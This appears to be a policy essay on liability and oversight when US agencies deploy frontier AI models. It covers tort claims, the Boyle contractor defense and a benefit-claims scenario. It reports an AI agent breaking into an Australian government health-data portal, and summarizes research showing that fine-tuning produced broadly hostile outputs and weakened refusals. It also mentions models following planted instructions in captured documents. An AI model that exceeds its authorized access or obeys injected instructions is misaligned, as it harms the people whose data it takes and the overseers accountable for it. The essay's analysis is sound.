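An agency that can stop a model often can't repair it. Retraining requires the model's weights, qualified engineers and the legal right to make changes, and Anthropic, for one, doesn't share its weights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's strategy on intellectual property in military AI "conflicted" and describes problems that had already impeded Project Maven. An agency that can only turn a model off will be reluctant to act on problems in a model it relies on.

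### Why a retrained model needs fresh tests

Retraining might stop a model from confusing names but give it a new fault, because extra training can change behavior it was never meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, only to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when users in the training data asked for flawed code to use in a class.

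An agency would have little reason to train its model on that kind of material, and later models may react differently. But the experiment shows why it isn't enough to test only the skill engineers meant to change. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even extra training on harmless examples could somewhat weaken a model's refusals.

This matters for government versions because developers adapt them on purpose. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to supply custom models to national security customers. A model trained to accept more military requests might also become more likely to follow a bad instruction in a captured document, and testing the public version won't show whether it has.

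The Pentagon is right to test each new version of Claude before approving it, but this is hard to do when a dangerous fault must be fixed within days. For those cases, an agency could prepare a smaller set of tests to run overnight. The set would include field reports whose correct summaries the agency already knows, and questions on unrelated subjects to catch side effects. The agency could then put the new model into limited use while the full evaluation continued, and keep the old one available in case the new one is worse.

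## Who is liable when a model fails in government use

People harmed by a faulty model may have nobody to sue, even if an official is to blame for leaving it running. US courts would decide most of these cases under rules much older than the technology. These rules protect the government from many lawsuits and sometimes protect its suppliers too.

### Suing the government

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order someone to pay damages. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government over a tort without its consent. For a long time, someone with such a claim had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill. In 1946 Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government over the negligence of federal employees at work, much as they could sue a private employer.

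*The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) reports that the government paid about $525 million under the act in fiscal year 2022. Judgments and settlements are paid from a standing Treasury fund, so an agency that uses a model carelessly may not have to pay from its own budget. Congress has also shielded federal employees from personal liability for torts they commit as part of their jobs.

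A claimant has to show that a federal employee was careless. A model isn't an employee, so the claimant has to point to a person, such as a manager who ignored complaints about the tool. Carelessness by a contractor's staff usually isn't enough. The LSU Law Center's *FTCA Liability* describes a man who sued over his wife's death after treatment in a program that the National Institutes of Health funded and ultimately controlled. The court dismissed the claim because the people running the program were not government employees. If an integrator's engineers set up a tool badly, the government could likewise argue that they were not its employees.

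The government may not be liable even when an official makes a careless decision. The Federal Tort Claims Act has an exception for "discretionary functions", which covers choices that involve policy judgment, including bad ones. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and whether policy considerations could have influenced it. The decision to let an AI agent review benefit claims would very likely fall under the exception. Skipping a test that a binding rule requires might not, because the official had no choice.

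The White House's testing requirements for high-impact civilian AI could therefore help a claimant argue in court that an official had no choice, although a waiver might restore that choice. In national security, President Trump repealed the 2024 rule against using a high-impact system that failed its tests, which makes that argument harder.

The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from the military's combat activities in wartime. If an officer abroad arrests the wrong man because a model confused two names, the man has no claim under the act, however careless the officer was. Another exception, for misrepresentation, would probably bar a claim by a veteran who missed a deadline because a government chatbot gave the wrong date.

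Soldiers face a further barrier in the Feres doctrine, which the Supreme Court created in 1950. It stops military personnel from suing the government over injuries "incident to service", and *Federal Tort Claims Act* (Burrows, 2007) lists it among the act's major exceptions. A soldier whose own side fires on his vehicle because a model misidentified it can't sue the Army. He may receive disability benefits without proving fault, but to seek damages he has to sue a contractor.

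### The defense for contractors who followed orders

Contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, but they can escape liability for a design the government chose. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

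By five votes to four, the justices held that state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design is a discretionary function because officials have to trade safety against combat effectiveness. If Boyle's father could have challenged that choice by suing the manufacturer, the exception would have given it little protection, and the manufacturer would have passed the cost back to the government in higher prices. The third condition exists because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to protect the contract.

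The Supreme Court also limited this protection. If a procurement officer orders stock helicopters "by model number", the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. Likewise, if a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so the contract does not excuse it from following those rules.

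Two rulings in 2026 made these defenses harder to use. An older defense comes from *Yearsley* (1940), in which a contractor escaped liability for washing away a landowner's property because it had built dikes as the government wanted. In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the company running an immigration detention center tried to appeal as soon as a judge rejected this defense. The Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* is a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued, so a contractor normally has to go through the trial before it can appeal. That gives claimants more leverage in settlement talks.

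The second ruling was the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided in April 2026. A Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, badly injuring Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The justices voted six to three to let Hencely's suit go ahead. They held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct being sued over, and that the exception for combat activities doesn't cover contractors.

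Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that such a trial could expose sensitive documents and put military decisions before a jury. His objection would be stronger in a case about AI targeting, where the evidence might include secret prompts and intelligence reports. The government can also ask a court to exclude state secrets, which sometimes ends the case. A claimant with a good argument under *Hencely* might therefore still lose for lack of evidence.

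Before these rulings, *The Sovereign Shield* (Elengold and Glater, 2021) argued that contractors were exploiting doctrines like these to act with impunity. The justices have since removed much of that protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to rethink their risks and prices.

### Whether anyone specified the model's behavior

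It is hard to say what "reasonably precise specifications" would be for a general-purpose model. An agency can specify that a model must summarize field reports, but no contract lists how it should handle every name that might appear in them. The developer doesn't specify that either, but trains the model on a huge amount of text and then tests how it behaves.

On one reading, a developer can rarely use the *Boyle* defense. An agency that orders a standard version of Claude or ChatGPT resembles the officer who orders helicopters by model number. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court repeated that contractors generally get no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the specifications don't address. Lower courts have also found vague instructions insufficient for the defense. The Fifth Circuit revived a suit over flooding during Hurricane Katrina because the Army's specifications for a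 contractor's work in New Orleans "were not reasonably precise".

Koesters and Lemons think in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that AI suppliers will struggle with all three conditions. Specifications for AI tend to describe what a system should do instead of how to build it, and a model conforms to them only most of the time. The supplier also usually understands how the model can fail better than the government does, so it has a lot to warn the government about.

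Microsoft's headset for soldiers, which Anduril later took over, raises the same problem. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up*, notes that the Army judged the headset by whether soldiers accepted it but never specified how to measure acceptance. Because the headset runs Anduril's software on Microsoft's hardware, an injured soldier might not even be able to find out which company caused the fault. The fault would be harder to trace with a frontier model that passes through a developer, a host and an integrator.

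A developer can answer that when Pentagon officials approved a version of Claude, they approved one particular set of weights, which is more precise than most blueprints. Designing the model doesn't rule out the defense, because the majority in *Boyle* rejected a rule that would have denied it to most contractors who took part in the design. The government only has to have considered the feature that caused the harm.

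This second reading is persuasive for features that officials discussed, such as a low refusal rate. It is much less so for ordinary errors, because an official who approves a model's billions of parameters hasn't considered whether they will make it confuse two men called Ahmed.

The developer also can't meet both of the first two conditions when the model makes an ordinary error. If the contract requires the model to match names correctly, a wrong match means the product didn't conform, so the developer fails the second condition. If the contract doesn't mention names, the government never approved the fault, so the developer fails the first.

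A developer would have a stronger defense against liability if its contract set a maximum error rate. Suppose the Pentagon agrees to accept up to two wrong matches in every 1,000, and the model stays within that limit in realistic tests. The Pentagon has then knowingly accepted some errors, and a court might treat a wrong match as the government's choice. Most public rules on government AI set no such limit, so both suppliers and the public have a reason to want one.

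The duty to warn can put careful developers at a disadvantage, though, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A developer that never checks whether its model confuses names has nothing to disclose, while one that checks, finds the fault and is slow to report it could lose the defense.

A supplier with a *Boyle* defense may still face a claim that it should have warned the product's users. Justia's *CACI No. 1247. Affirmative Defense*, a page on California's standard jury instructions, quotes a Ninth Circuit ruling that the defense doesn't cover a failure to warn unless government specifications dictated the decision about warnings. An integrator could thus have a defense for a tool's design but not for a user manual that left out the tool's known faults.

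Courts disagree on whether *Boyle* applies outside the military. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth has generally refused. The paper also describes the use of *Boyle* for service contracts as unsettled. A model that runs on a company's own cloud looks more like a service than like equipment, so that dispute could decide many AI cases.

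### What an injured person still has to prove

A claimant who defeats the *Boyle* defense must still show that the company had a duty to take care, failed in it and caused the harm. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends ordinary negligence as the best basis for such claims because it can adapt to a technology with so many uses. But negligence is difficult to prove when nobody can fully explain why a model did something, and many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

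Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model does something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing. Courts would also let a jury infer carelessness from certain malfunctions, such as when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. The second change would help someone whose data an agent stole. Neither change would clearly help a person who lost benefits because an agent misread a form. That looks like a clerical error, although a jury might decide that the agent fell short of what people can legitimately expect.

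He also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. Government needs those disclosures because it relies on developers for much of what it knows about their models. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but it's a poor substitute for that check.

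Another approach is to hold vendors liable under the Constitution. *AI Systems as State Actors*, a 2019 article by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, describes state governments that said they could not explain or fix AI tools they had bought, arguing in effect that "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should sometimes treat the vendor as part of the government, so that people can sue it for violating their constitutional rights. This would suit a benefits system that makes decisions without giving people a fair hearing. It fits less well when a vendor supplies a general model and the agency decides how to use it.

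Foreigners might sue under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets them bring claims in American courts over some violations of international law. Koesters and Lemons read a split 2026 ruling, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, as opening contractors to liability for conspiring with their military customers, and they can imagine similar claims over AI targeting. A claimant would presumably need evidence that the company agreed to something unlawful, and selling the military a model wouldn't be enough.

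Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Koesters and Lemons warn that statements about accuracy, rates of invented answers or human oversight could lead to such cases, and that former employees can start them. The law makes it risky for a supplier to exaggerate how well its model works, but the money goes to the government and the whistleblower, not to the person the model harmed.

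### Indemnities and liability caps

The government can also promise in advance to pay a supplier's losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) notes that the government has sometimes agreed to cover what contractors owe to outsiders. Agencies generally can't make open-ended promises of this kind, because Congress controls how much they may spend. The main exception is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, which lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies, with high-level approval, cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that insurance doesn't pay for. The standard clause excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers.

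A model that helps aim missile interceptors might count as unusually hazardous, but one that sorts benefit claims almost certainly wouldn't. The public parts of the Pentagon's AI contracts contain no such promise, though much of the contracts' text is redacted.

An indemnity is better for the victim than the *Boyle* defense, which can leave an injured person with nothing. With an indemnity, the person can still win damages, and taxpayers pay them. But a developer with an indemnity has less reason to be careful, so an agency that grants one should ask for thorough testing and prompt warnings in return.

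Congress has passed a narrower law for antiterrorism products. According to the National Law Review, it caps the liability of sellers approved by the Department of Homeland Security, and sellers with full certification also get a presumption that the contractor defense applies. The law is meant for lawsuits that follow a terrorist attack, so it would not help the supplier of an AI agent that made mistakes in ordinary office work.

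Software companies' contracts often cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees and make no promise that the output is correct. The law firm Jones Walker warns that liability for AI increasingly rests with the organizations that deploy it. Suppliers have a reasonable case for caps, because a company that charges a few cents to read a claim can't insure every decision an agency bases on the output. But a cap also means the company best able to fix the model may have little money at stake. A cap binds only the parties who agreed to it, so it doesn't stop an outsider from suing for more.

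### Ten thousand closed benefit claims

Suppose a civilian agency uses an AI agent to check whether people still qualify for a benefit worth $1,000 a month. After a model update, the agent starts treating a missing form as a refusal to cooperate and wrongly closes 10,000 claims. The agency takes two months to restore them.

The agency then owes $20 million in missed payments, but this isn't a new loss, since it owed the money anyway. The mistake causes two real losses:

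- The agency spends $4 million: $300 to reopen each claim, and $1 million to do the agent's work by hand.
- Some 2,000 of the claimants fall behind on rent or loans, at an average cost of $3,000 each, or $6 million in all.

Under its contract with the agency, the integrator earns $2 million a year and promises to test every new model on 500 old claims before using it. It skips the test, which would have exposed the fault. Its liability to the agency is capped at one year's fees. The host gives the integrator two weeks' notice of updates, as it promised. The developer earns $500,000 a year from the integrator and promises nothing about accuracy or known faults. Its liability is capped at the same amount. It had found the problem with missing forms in its own tests but told nobody.

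Under these terms, the agency can recover $2 million from the integrator and must bear the other $2 million itself. The integrator can't recover its share from the host, which kept its promise, or from the developer, which made no promise. The table also shows what happens if only one term changes.

| Who bears the $10 million | Original terms | Developer must report known faults | Integrator must compensate claimants, outside its cap |
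|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Integrator | $2 million | $1.5 million | $8 million |
| Host | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer | $0 | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Claimants | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |

A clause requiring the developer to report known faults shifts only $500,000 of the loss to the developer, assuming the integrator can recover up to the cap despite its own mistake. The clause is worth much more if the developer obeys it, because a warning before the update could have prevented the whole loss.

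Far more money is at stake if the integrator must compensate claimants. No sensible company would take on an $8 million risk for a $2 million contract without insurance, so the integrator would raise its price to cover the premium. The agency would then pay for the protection in advance, which seems fair because the agency chose to automate the work and the claimants had no say.

Under the original terms, the claimants would have to try the courts. They could get the $20 million back by appealing to the agency, but the other $6 million is much harder to recover from the government. The decision to use the agent was probably discretionary, and the laws on Social Security and veterans' benefits send most disputes through their own appeals, leaving little room for a tort suit.

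A suit against the companies has a somewhat better chance. The integrator couldn't rely on *Boyle*, because it broke its promise to test the update, much as Fluor allegedly broke its promise to supervise. The developer would also have trouble relying on it, since the agency never specified how the model should treat a missing form. If a court put 70% of the fault on the integrator and 30% on the developer, the integrator would owe the claimants $4.2 million and the developer would owe $1.8 million, more than three times its contractual cap. But the claimants' losses are purely financial, and in many states that alone could defeat the suit.

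### Who has answered for known failures

The clearest case of a supplier paying comes from Australia. In 2025 the government published a report on its welfare system that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The 237-page report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Chris Rudge, an outside researcher at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm (Newsday, 2025). In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, but said that the findings and recommendations still stood (Fortune, 2025).

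Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000, or about 22% of the price, CFO Dive reported. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have paid anything. Deloitte was the sensible party to pay, because it had promised the department a sound report and could have checked the references. The department also had the report before publication and missed the errors. The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, later found false citations in a costly Deloitte health report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. No refund had been announced when Fortune covered the story that November.

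US agencies have made mistakes with tools they built themselves. ProPublica reported in 2025 that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and that it valued some small contracts at $34 million. The engineer admitted there had been mistakes. No supplier is known to have paid for them, and it is hard to see why one should, since the government built the tool and decided how to use it.

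Evidence is thinner for military failures. The most serious case in which people have suspected that AI played a part is the strike on an Iranian school, which may have resulted from old data. The Pentagon was still investigating the strike in March 2026, according to TechNode Global, and no public evidence shows that a model chose the school or passed on the old data. The victims' families couldn't sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act in any case, because the deaths happened abroad and in combat. The military can make payments to civilians it harms, but it doesn't have to.

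An analysis in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon should answer for mistakes made with military AI and that nobody should expect private companies to guard against its misuse. That is right about the decision to strike, but a supplier should bear some responsibility if it knew that its model gave old data the same weight as new and did not disclose this.

In another Australian case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government wasn't the customer in this case. The magazine Information Age reported in November that Australian officials didn't learn of the break-in until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

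Because Australia hadn't bought the agent's services, no contract capped OpenAI's liability or set a deadline for reporting the breach. The contractor defense wouldn't apply, since Australia had approved nothing. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system accesses data without authorization. A criminal case could be difficult if no person intended the break-in. A civil claim would more likely depend on whether OpenAI had taken enough care to contain the agent, and on whether the three-month delay made the harm worse.
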